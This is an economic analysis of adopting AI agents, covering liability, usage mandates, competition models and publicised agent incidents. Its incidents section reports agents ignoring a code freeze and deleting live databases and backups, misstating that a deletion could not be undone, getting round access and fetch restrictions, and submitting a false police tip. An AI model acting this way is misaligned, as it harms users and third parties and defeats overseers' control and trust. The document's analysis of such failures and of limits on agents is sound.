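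Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, or 22%. The government kept a corrected version and said the substance of the review had not changed. If so, a partial refund may have been fair, but taxpayers had paid the firm to be careful, and an outsider had to find the mistakes. Deloitte (2025) admitted in a letter of apology that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". The letterhead carries a standard notice that a scheme under Australian professional standards legislation limits the firm's liability. A client with a much larger loss might therefore have struggled to recover all of it, even if the firm was clearly at fault.

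Lawyers have less protection from their mistakes, because courts can penalize them personally. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that an Ontario lawyer had to pay C$31,150 to the Law Society of Ontario, the profession's regulator. An expert called this the highest such amount any Canadian court or tribunal has ordered.

A federal judge in New York went further and imposed a sanction that ended the case, so a client can lose because of a lawyer's mistake. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, the lawyer then had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, who would otherwise have borne the cost of checking them.

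Blame is harder to assign when several people handle the same document. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. Similarly, an employee who has to approve an agent's work just before a deadline is responsible for the result but has little chance to check it.

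### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency shows what can happen when an organization profits from its errors. In October 2013, the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect fraud. MiDAS was much older and simpler than today's AI agents, but it made decisions and issued penalties, often without human review. The agency also wanted to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff.

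Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, gives the results of a later review:

| How the agency decided | Fraud findings | Share wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,000 |
| By computer with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | About 10,000 |
| All cases | 62,784 | About 70% | About 44,000 |

The total matches the figure of about 44,000 in a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Many accounts, including Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024), instead give an error rate of 93%. The Associated Press (2017) attributes that rate to an earlier review of more than 20,000 cases that the computer had handled alone, so it does not describe all the findings. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds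 for false jobless fraud* (2017) makes the opposite mistake by applying the 85% to every case. It also reports that the 62,784 findings involved 49,910 people, which helps explain why Carr says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, not 44,000.

Claimants had to repay their benefits plus a 400% penalty, so someone who received $10,000 could owe $50,000 plus interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Some people went bankrupt or lost their homes. Kohl writes in *Automated Stategraft* that the agency sent many notices to old addresses and treated a finding as final if the claimant did not appeal within 30 days. The agency kept collecting some of these debts after apologizing for the false accusations.

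Meanwhile, income from penalties and interest raised the balance of the agency's fund from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. The fund later reached $155 million, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, and state legislators voted to use $10 million of it to balance the budget. In the single-task formula, the agency's loss per error was negative. As long as few people appealed successfully, a higher error rate made the system look more profitable. Charette reports that the agency defended the system against internal warnings.

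The state eventually returned some of the money. The agency announced refunds of $20.8 million in 2017, and the State of Michigan (2022) agreed to a further $20 million settlement. But because of a filing deadline, the state's Supreme Court had ruled in 2019 that only people who first had money taken on or after March 9, 2015 could join the lawsuit. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that about 3,200 people shared the settlement, roughly 8% of those wrongly accused. Their lawyer said each would get back more than they had lost.

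Taxpayers paid for the settlement, and the state also decided to spend $78 million on a replacement system, which it hired Deloitte to build. Claimants brought a separate lawsuit, in which the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (2023) lists three companies and two agency officials as defendants. The system's supplier said that MiDAS worked as the state had intended. That defense may be harder to use for an AI agent, because neither the supplier nor the buyer can specify in advance everything the agent will do, so each can blame the other instead.

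### Contracts, insurance and the law

Contracts and laws often assign the cost of an error to a party that didn't cause it. If a contract limits what a supplier owes, the buyer bears the rest of the loss and may pass it on through its own terms. A low limit can still be efficient if the buyer can catch errors more easily than the supplier, as a law firm can by looking up every case an AI cites. It works badly if only the supplier can see why the agent fails, or if the loss falls on people who never agreed to any contract.

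Catalini and colleagues want governments to make firms that use agents pay for the harm those agents cause, through strict liability (responsibility regardless of fault), compulsory insurance or capital reserves that grow with the risk. They expect suppliers to compete by guaranteeing results, for instance by selling a tax return with compensation if it is wrong. They expect firms to pay for expert checking in fields where failure is expensive for the firms themselves, such as health care and finance, and to skip it where the harm is spread thinly over many people.

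Insurance makes a large loss bearable without necessarily making anyone more careful. If an insurer charged the refund firm a flat premium and covered every wrong refund in full, the firm would save money by dropping its $1 check. To prevent this, the insurer has to tie the premium to the firm's checking and error record. Catalini and colleagues therefore call for standard incident reports and records of what agents have done. Many firms could not supply such records, judging by Dataiku's survey of British information officers. Private insurers may also be unable to cover failures that hit many firms at once, for example because the firms all use the same model.

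Public agencies face a more direct rule. Kohl cites November 2023 guidance from the US Department of Labor that bars states from letting such systems decide unemployment claims without human review. This would have stopped the worst of Michigan's errors, but perhaps not the rest, because staff can take part in a decision without checking it. In Michigan, 44% of the findings with some staff involvement were also wrong.

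### Whether liability has changed how organizations use AI

Michigan is the clearest case of an organization changing course. Under pressure from the federal government, it stopped issuing fraud findings by computer alone in September 2015. Claimants filed a federal lawsuit that same month. The threat of liability may have helped, but the state's Supreme Court did not confirm until 2022 that claimants could seek damages. The agency kept the rest of the system running but had employees make the fraud decisions.

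Lawyers still file invented citations despite the penalties, as the Ontario case from June 2026 shows. The penalties may still be deterring some of them, because far more lawyers now use AI and many may have started checking more carefully. But small penalties are a weak reason to check. If checking a filing takes $300 worth of a lawyer's time, a $3,000 penalty justifies the check only if skipping it carries at least a 10% risk of that penalty. A $39,000 penalty justifies it at a risk of about 0.8%. Damage to the lawyer's reputation lowers both thresholds.

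In the Air Canada and Deloitte cases, the customer or the government got some money back after someone other than the company had found the error. Neither case shows that the company then used less AI, and there is no strong reason to expect that it would. In the refund example, a firm that bears the full $200 of every loss adds the $1 check and keeps using the agent, because the agent and the check together still cost less than a clerk and miss fewer errors. Full liability would make the firm give up the agent only if no affordable check could catch enough of its mistakes.

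## How competition, management orders and expected improvement affect adoption

Some firms keep using an agent that costs more than it saves. Their managers may fear falling behind rivals, expect better models to make the agent worthwhile, or have orders from their superiors to use AI. These motives often occur together, but they don't justify the same amount of spending.

### Rivals that adopt first

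Suppose every firm in a market pays clerks $10 to process a claim and charges its clients about the same. If rivals get an agent to do it for $8, including the cost of errors and checks, competition pushes the price towards $8, and a firm that keeps its clerks loses up to $2 per claim. That firm should switch, but only because the agent already costs less than the clerks. If the agent really costs $11 once all its errors are found, rivals that charge $8 lose $3 per claim, and a firm that can afford to wait should keep its clerks. Competition justifies using an unprofitable agent only if starting early brings a lasting benefit, such as customers who won't switch back.

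Even a tool that works perfectly may put little pressure on rivals. Gans (2022), in *AI Adoption in a Competitive Market*, models many small firms that sell the same product and have to hire workers before they know how strong demand will be:

output of a firm = L^α

price = θ − total output

L is the amount of labour, and θ is the strength of demand. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how much output rises as a firm adds workers. An AI tool predicts demand perfectly, so a firm that adopts it can hire more people when the price will be high and fewer when it will be low.

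If α is ½ and θ is equally likely to be 1 or 2, the first firm to adopt earns 25% more than the others, before paying for the tool. The advantage shrinks to 11% once everyone else has adopted it, because all the adopters expand when demand is strong, which evens out the price. Firms without the tool earn the same as before. When α is below ½, adopters produce less on average, which raises the average price, so firms without the tool gain from their rivals' adoption, though they lose from it when α is above ½.

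Gans concludes that in this last case every firm adopts if the first one finds it worthwhile, but the model's formulas don't support that. With the same demand and an α of two-thirds, adoption by everyone else cuts a holdout's profit by about 5% and its potential gain from adopting by almost three-quarters. A manager whose profits fall after rivals adopt may therefore feel more pressure to follow them, despite having less to gain. The pressure is more justified in the long run, when firms can also change how much capital they use. Adoption then lowers the average price, and a firm without the tool can no longer cover its costs.

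The model fits agents poorly, because its AI never errs and only predicts demand. Agents take over tasks. Gans treats task automation as an ordinary cost saving, which reduces the profits of firms that don't adopt it, so the claims example is closer to the choice most firms face. In the model, firms without the tool can sometimes infer demand from the wages that adopters pay, and so get part of the benefit without adopting it. Something similar may happen with agents, since a firm learns something when it watches its rivals' agents fail in public.

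### Betting on better models

Suppose a pilot costs $100,000 and produces nothing useful with today's models, but has a 40% chance of becoming worth $500,000 when better models arrive. Its expected net value is 0.4 × $500,000 − $100,000 = $100,000. A firm that can afford to lose $100,000 could reasonably go ahead, although it would have a 60% chance of losing the money.

Expected improvement is also a reason to wait. If the firm can see next year whether the models have improved, and run the same pilot only if they have, the expected net value is 0.4 × ($500,000 − $100,000) = $160,000. That is $60,000 more than starting now, because the firm doesn't pay for a pilot that would fail. Starting now is better only if a late start would reduce the value of success by more than $150,000.

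Adopting agents late could put a firm at a disadvantage if it needs experience that it can't buy later. That experience may include records of which of the firm's own cases an agent gets wrong, and reviewers' skill at spotting the agent's typical mistakes. It doesn't include general advice that any consultant will sell next year, or workarounds for weaknesses that the next model won't have. Some of the experience also goes out of date with each model upgrade.

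Firms can often stay prepared more cheaply. The firm could spend $20,000 collecting test cases and running them on each new model. If that prevented any loss from starting late, the expected net value would be $140,000, which is still better than starting the full pilot now.

Using an agent early can also reveal its risks. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models a planner who decides how widely a whole society uses AI in each of two periods. AI brings a benefit b and, if it turns out to be harmful, a larger damage d. The planner puts the chance of harm at μ. The harm shows only in use, and the chance of noticing it in the first period equals the share of full adoption. If the planner adopts AI fully and can withdraw it later,

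payoff = b − μ × d + δ × (1 − μ) × b

The last term is the second period, which has a weight of δ. It contains no damage because the planner has by then withdrawn any AI that proved harmful. With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, a planner who could learn nothing from use should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. A planner who learns from use should adopt it up to a chance of about 39%. (The paper's printed formula for this threshold has a sign error and would give 61%.)

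The case for adopting early is weaker if the planner can't withdraw the AI later. At a 20% chance of harm, the planner then does best to adopt about two-thirds of the full amount in the first period. Gans finds that if laboratory tests would reveal the harm anyway, learning is no reason to adopt early, and can be a reason to wait when adoption is irreversible.

Part of this argument applies to a firm, because some failures appear only in use, such as when reviewers stop paying attention after weeks of correct output. But a firm can probably find the most common problems by giving an agent 5% of its customer chats, while the planner needs full adoption to be sure of noticing harm. A firm can also let its rivals go first, which a whole society can't do. The planner also counts harm to everyone, while a firm may ignore harm to its customers.

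### Orders and usage targets

Many employees use AI because a manager has told them to. Shopify's chief executive, Toby Lütke, told staff in a memo that embracing AI was "a baseline expectation" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). In September 2026 Lütke complained about "slop grenades", meaning AI-written emails and code that make extra work for colleagues. The software company that He et al. studied ordered its developers to double their output.

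The Chinese business site Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026) reports that Meta's head of human resources told employees "AI-driven impact" would be a focus of their 2026 performance reviews. Twenty-six employees have sued Meta over its layoffs, alleging that the company took into account their use of tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process and suppliers bill for. They say the count kept running during sick and maternity leave, which lowered their scores.

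The best measurement of a usage target's effect comes from a large medical-device company in China. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company gave about 5,000 employees an AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required 200 queries a month and fined people who repeatedly fell short about 2% of their monthly pay. By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once. It was a chatbot that searched company information, not an agent, but people would probably respond similarly to a quota for using agents.

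After complaints that 200 queries took too much time, the company halved the target. Some branches switched in July, others later, and 15 kept the old target until the end of the year.

| Use of the assistant | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Active users who submitted exactly the target number | 12% | 11% |
| Active users who exceeded the target by more than 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeated or unrelated to work | 31% | 18% |

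Gong and colleagues compared branches that had switched to the lower target with branches that had not, and estimate that the switch reduced use by about 29 queries per person per month. About 26 of those were repeated or unrelated to work, and the change in useful queries was too small to distinguish from zero.

Monthly sales per salesperson also rose by 7%, which is surprisingly large given that 29 queries take less than two and a half hours a month, even at five minutes each. The old target may have hurt sales by more than the lost time suggests because employees rushed to meet it at the end of the month, but the sales data come from only eight branches. The study also compares a high target with a lower one, so it doesn't show that the company would have done better with no target. The original order probably did get many people to try the assistant.

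Research by Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford suggests that requiring employees to use AI may raise productivity at first, but that they later feel devalued and find ways to comply in name only (Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?*, 2026).

Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, describes reports that Amazon employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a usage ranking. Amazon had told them that usage would not affect their reviews, but several feared that managers were watching it anyway. The company closed the ranking in May 2026. Osmonbekov reports that in October it told engineers that token counts were a "deeply flawed" measure of productivity and that work that doesn't benefit from AI "is a finding, not a failing". Amazon still allows managers to use the counts and encourages them to compare the heaviest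 and lightest users on their teams.

Management orders can keep an unreliable tool in use when the person using it would rather stop. In *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (Bansal, 2026), an Amazon developer said the company's coding tool often produced flawed code that she had to fix or discard. She and many of her colleagues didn't feel much faster with it. Such impressions can be wrong, but the developers in METR's first trial erred in the other direction, overestimating how much AI helped them.

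Investors may add to the pressure. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Roytburg, and the rising value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic accounted for almost half of its recent profits. Such a company has reasons to be seen using AI that are unrelated to whether an agent saves money. Most firms have no such stake, so the technology companies with the best-known usage rankings are a poor guide to other firms.

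Some employers have since become more interested in costs and results. TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use* reports that Microsoft began asking for meaningful outcomes after finding that some employees spent between $10,000 and $28,000 a month on tokens. According to a leaked memo described in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026), the consultancy Accenture pays centrally for $29 of Claude use per person per month and charges the rest to projects. Accenture denies that the $29 is a firm limit. *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) reports that the security company Mimecast grades employees on their use of AI but gives no credit for saving time.

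### Use without permission

Other employees use AI against their employer's wishes. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 66% of office workers in a survey, apparently run by the software company PagerDuty, admitted to secretly using AI tools their employer had banned. The figure covers AI tools in general, and many of these workers were probably using ordinary chatbots rather than agents.

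People who break a rule to use a tool must find it useful, so orders from management can't explain all of the adoption. But the tool may be useful only to them. The worker saves an hour, while the employer bears the risk when someone pastes confidential data into a public chatbot. The same division of benefit and risk leads workers to skip checks in the model by Huang and colleagues. It also gives a cautious employer a reason to approve an imperfect agent, because workers may otherwise use tools that the employer can't monitor at all.

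### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, expected AI to replace much of its customer-service staff. It stopped hiring, and in early 2024 it launched an assistant built on OpenAI's technology. The company said the assistant handled two-thirds of customer-service conversations within a month, as Gizmodo reports, and did the work of 700 full-time employees. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, promised staff that some of the savings would go into their pay. This helped win them over, according to Fortune (2024), and gave them a financial reason to find more work to automate.

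In May 2025, Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began hiring freelance customer-service workers but kept its policy of not replacing other employees who left.

Klarna's retreat was only partial. It kept the assistant, and by February 2026 it was saying that the assistant did the work of 800 people. ITPro reports that customer support had become cheaper and revenue per employee had risen. Automating most conversations and paying people to handle the rest may have been sensible. But these are mostly Klarna's own figures, and the 800 figure is based on the number of conversations, so it doesn't measure how well the assistant handled them.

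Fortune (2026) reports that Siemiatkowski expects the workforce to shrink from 3,000 to below 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year. At that rate, the workforce would fall below 2,000 within two years if the company replaced nobody, so the forecast allows for quite a lot of hiring.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia retreated more quickly. In July 2025 the bank said it would cut 90 jobs, including 45 that it planned to replace with an AI voice bot on its customer inquiry line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. It expected the bot to handle simple questions and said it had already cut calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank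 Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The union took the bank to the workplace relations tribunal.

Both could have been right about the calls. If the bot handled 2,000 calls a week but customers made 3,000 more than before, employees would have had 1,000 more to answer. But the bank's figure looks too small to justify the cut. For 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about nine each per working day, which is much less than a full workload unless the calls were very long.

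In August the bank reversed the decision. It told HRD that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 roles were not redundant (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*). It apologized and let the employees choose whether to keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave. The statement was about the jobs, so it doesn't show whether the bank kept using the bot.

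In both companies, the decision about staff caused more trouble than the decision to use AI. A firm can switch off a voice bot in an afternoon, but it can't quickly replace 45 people who know its customers. Keeping them until the bot is shown to work makes adoption reversible, and in Gans's model, reversibility is the condition for starting early to be the better choice. Their wages are then part of the cost of the experiment, a part the bank seems to have left out.

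### Telling a reasoned bet from imitation

A failed pilot doesn't show that a firm was just copying others, since the $100,000 bet fails six times out of ten. Written forecasts would be better evidence. If a firm gives each of ten unrelated pilots a 40% chance of success and all ten fail, its forecasts were almost certainly too optimistic, because accurate ones would be followed by ten failures only about 0.6% of the time. A firm that never wrote down what it expected, or what result would make it stop, can call any outcome a success.

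The timing of adoption can also help distinguish firms betting on better models from those imitating rivals. A firm betting on better models should expand an agent's work when the agent improves on the firm's own cases, and wait where starting late would do little harm. An imitator expands after a rival's announcement, regardless of its own test results. In an industry where firms make reasoned bets, those whose work best suits agents should therefore adopt first, whereas imitation would lead suitable and unsuitable firms to adopt at about the same time.

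Copying a rival's decision to adopt an agent can be reasonable if the rival has tested it carefully on similar work, but there is much less reason to do so if the rival was also copying. If ten firms adopt an agent because of one successful pilot, an eleventh firm that counts them as ten successes is relying on a single result.

How a firm responds to evidence that AI isn't helping also matters. Amazon's guidance asks engineers to document where AI doesn't help, which a token count can't show. If managers then stop expecting engineers to use it there, the company is learning from its bet. Commonwealth Bank's admission suggests a careless assessment, though not necessarily one copied from another bank. Klarna can hardly have been imitating anyone, because Siemiatkowski had wanted it to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig". Its bet was reasoned only if it had decided beforehand how much quality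 to give up for the savings, and his remark about cost suggests that it hadn't.

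## Incidents that agents caused and the limits set afterwards

An organization can keep a mediocre agent for years without anyone having to defend it, but when an agent deletes a live database, the organization has to decide what to do about it. Between 2024 and 2026, Replit, Amazon, New York City and Anthropic each had an AI system fail publicly. None of them abandoned the system immediately, and each changed how people could use it.

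### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's agent, which builds and runs apps from plain-language instructions. The agent could change both the app's code and its live database. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without permission, but it deleted the database anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

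Before the agent deleted the database, Lemkin had already complained of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", according to Tom's Hardware. He still seemed positive at the end of the eighth day, because he liked the agent's writing and the way it responded to ideas. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces his post from the ninth day, in which he describes getting up early the day before, excited to return to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". He and the agent improved the app's main pages that day, and then the agent deleted the database.

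Lemkin therefore knew about a specific, repeated fault and kept using the agent because it was producing work he wanted. He seems to have misjudged how much damage a fault could do more than how often faults happened, since the earlier ones had mostly wasted his time.

The deletion did less lasting damage than the headlines suggested. The agent told Lemkin that nobody could undo it, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. According to the technology blogger Vanlightly, Lemkin tried the rollback against the agent's advice and recovered the data. A more trusting user might have given up, so people who rely on an agent need to know how to restore their data without asking it.

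Replit's chief executive apologized after the company's agent destroyed data in a live database. The company kept selling the agent, but it separated development databases from live ones, so that the same mistake during development would destroy only test data. It also introduced a safer rollback.

### PocketOS and its backups

Nine months later, a similar deletion did more damage at PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted them. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

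The agent had been working in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the access tokens had broad permissions, so the agent could reach the live system from staging. Railway's interface let one command delete a storage volume without asking for confirmation. The backups were on the same volume as the live data, so the deletion erased both.

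The disruption to PocketOS and its customers lasted about 30 hours, and the company began rebuilding what it could by hand. Crane and Railway say the data has since been restored (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

Crane complained that Railway had been promoting coding agents to its customers, and put more blame on the surrounding systems than on the model. That seems fair, because a token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, and a backup stored elsewhere would have shortened the disruption. A confirmation step is less certain to help, because an agent that has decided to delete a volume may also confirm the deletion unless a person has to do it. By Crane's reasoning, a company in this position should repair its permissions and backups, and could then keep using the agent.

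### Amazon's disputed outage

In December 2025, part of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was disrupted, and the Financial Times later linked the disruption to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report, engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also described a second incident, involving another Amazon tool. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro.

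Amazon rejected the newspaper's account and blamed user error in configuring access controls. It said the disruption was limited to one of 39 regions and affected only Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their cloud spending, and that no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization before every action by default, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

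The company also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, saying that a person or any other tool could have made the same error. Gizmodo answers that an agent nevertheless made it. Broad permissions are dangerous whoever holds them, but an engineer fixing a spending report would probably hesitate before deleting the environment it runs in. The same permissions are more dangerous when held by an agent that treats deletion as an ordinary repair.

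Amazon now requires a colleague to review access to live systems. This rule makes sense under either explanation, and it let the company keep using Kiro.

Two months earlier, Amazon had a much larger outage, which it blamed on a bug in its conventional automation software. The outage lasted 15 hours and disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo. A company deciding whether to ban agents after a small agent-caused outage should consider both kinds of failure, though one large outage doesn't show that conventional software is riskier than agents.

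### New York City's chatbot

New York City's business chatbot only answers questions, so it isn't an agent in the strict sense. Mayor Eric Adams's administration released it in the fall of 2023 to help business owners check city rules. In March 2024 two news organizations, The Markup and THE CITY, found that some of its answers would lead businesses to break the law, for example by taking a cut of their employees' tips.

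Days later, Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city had left the chatbot on its official website. Adams said he had told the team to fix the problems. Meanwhile, THE CITY (2024) found that the chatbot was still encouraging illegal behavior and that the city had changed the warning on its page. The old warning was that answers might occasionally be "incorrect, harmful or biased". In the new one, the city called the chatbot "a beta product" and told users to double-check all its answers and not to treat them as legal advice.

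A warning like this does little to make a tool worth using. A business owner who double-checks every answer saves hardly any time, and one who ignores the warning is as likely to break the law as they would be without it. The city had little financial reason to do more because businesses and their workers bore most of the harm.

The Markup (2026) reports that in January 2026 the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, named cutting the chatbot as one way to save money while the city faced a $12 billion budget gap. The first reports that the chatbot gave illegal advice had appeared nearly two years earlier.

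### Claude on real websites

The failures Anthropic reported in October 2026 came from its own tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee.
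- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching webpages.

US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms. On July 18, Claude filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to recall someone matching the description near the street named on the page.

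The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The instructions listed forbidden actions, so they allowed anything nobody had thought to forbid. On random webpages, a short list of permitted actions, such as reading, searching and following links, would have been safer. But a better list would not have fixed all four kinds of failure, because in some of them the agents got around an existing restriction.

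Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). That protects outsiders, but it probably makes the evaluations less realistic, so a model that behaves well on saved copies of websites may still misbehave on real ones.

### Why publicized incidents give no failure rate

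These cases show how agents fail but not how often, because news reports give neither the total number of failures nor the number of attempts. The public knows about the Replit and PocketOS deletions because Lemkin and Crane posted about them, and Crane's post went viral. If Anthropic had not searched its records and published what it found, the false police tip would probably still be regarded as ordinary spam.

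Incident lists have the same gaps because they draw on published reports. The AI Incident Database's record of the Replit case includes The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), a news story based on Lemkin's claims. An AI system wrote the OECD incident monitor's PocketOS entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which mentions significant data loss, but Leib reported three days later that the data was back. Publicity can also bring similar cases to light. A few days after the Replit story, Vanlightly found a report that Google's Gemini coding agent had deleted a user's files. The Cost Explorer case shouldn't count as an AI failure if Amazon is right about it.

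Even a company with complete records can have trouble choosing the denominator for an incident rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of a model's work, and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

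The first search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, and the second found four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million. Neither rate predicts what a customer will experience. The first search covered only security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. The second deliberately included much unrelated work, and only 9.2 million of its transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look. Surveys of incidents don't predict this either, because they count organizations instead of tasks.

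### What each limit changes

The average loss per task from missed errors is the agent's error rate, times the share of errors that checks miss, times the loss per missed error. Limits on an agent lower one or more of these three factors.

Separate test systems, narrow permissions and backups reduce the loss from each error. An agent that works on a copy can ruin only the copy, provided that it is cut off from everything else. In Anthropic's security tests, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the system connected. At PocketOS, an access token let the agent reach the live system from the test system. An organization should therefore test such a boundary by trying to cross it before relying on it.

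Permissions work better when the computer system enforces them. Lemkin's code freeze prohibited the agent from changing the database but left it able to delete it. A read-only login would have prevented the deletion, unless the agent could find another login. It would also have stopped the agent from making useful changes to the data.

A backup limits the damage if it is stored separately, the agent can't delete it, and someone has restored data from it. It can't undo some other mistakes, such as sending an email in error or leaking a customer list.

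Approval and escalation catch more errors. Approval requires a person to agree before the agent acts, as with Amazon's new reviews. People tend to approve nearly everything when requests are constant, so approval is probably best kept for actions that can't be undone. Escalation takes less time because only some cases go to a person, but it works only if the right cases are chosen. An agent that is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right is bad at choosing them, so fixed rules are safer, such as sending every refund above $500 to a clerk.

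Limiting an agent to a narrow list of tasks reduces its error rate by keeping it away from work it does badly. The organization needs to know which work that is, and can find out by running a trial that records errors by type of task.

An invented example shows how much the choice of limit can matter. An agent does maintenance tasks for $95 less than an engineer, but once in every 1,000 tasks it deletes the live database, which costs the firm $200,000. Engineers never do this. The firm has three possible limits:

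- A separate, tested backup costs $5 per task and cuts the loss from a deletion to $10,000.
- Approval by a colleague costs $5 per task and stops half of the deletions.
- A task list costs nothing to run and leaves engineers to do the 200 tasks that cause 80% of the deletions.

| Limits | Tasks the agent does | Average deletion loss per task | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $200 | −$105,000 |
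| Backup | 1,000 | $10 | $80,000 |
| Approval | 1,000 | $100 | −$10,000 |
| Task list | 800 | $50 | $36,000 |
| Backup and approval | 1,000 | $5 | $80,000 |
| Backup and task list | 800 | $2.50 | $70,000 |

The backup turns a large loss into a large gain. With the backup in place, approval saves only as much as it costs. The task list lowers the gain by $10,000 because it excludes 200 riskier tasks that are worth giving to the agent when there is a backup.

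Testing the backup is also worth a lot. If the backup failed to restore the data one time in five, the gain would fall from $80,000 to $42,000. If it always disappeared along with the live data, as at PocketOS, the firm would lose $110,000, more than it would lose without a backup, because it would also have paid for one.

The ranking changes when nobody can reverse the harm. If the agent's rare mistake is to publish customers' records, also at a cost of $200,000, the backup is worthless. The best combination is then approval and the task list, with a gain of $52,000. A firm should therefore choose its limits according to the kind of mistake it fears.

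### Staged autonomy in Utah

Utah set limits of all these kinds before its newest medical pilot began. In October 2026, the state allowed the company Nolla Health to use an AI system to issue first-time acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin (Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The service has three stages of physician review and starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

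| Patients | What the physician does | If there are no errors by the end of the stage, the true error rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | 0.6% |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the sample |

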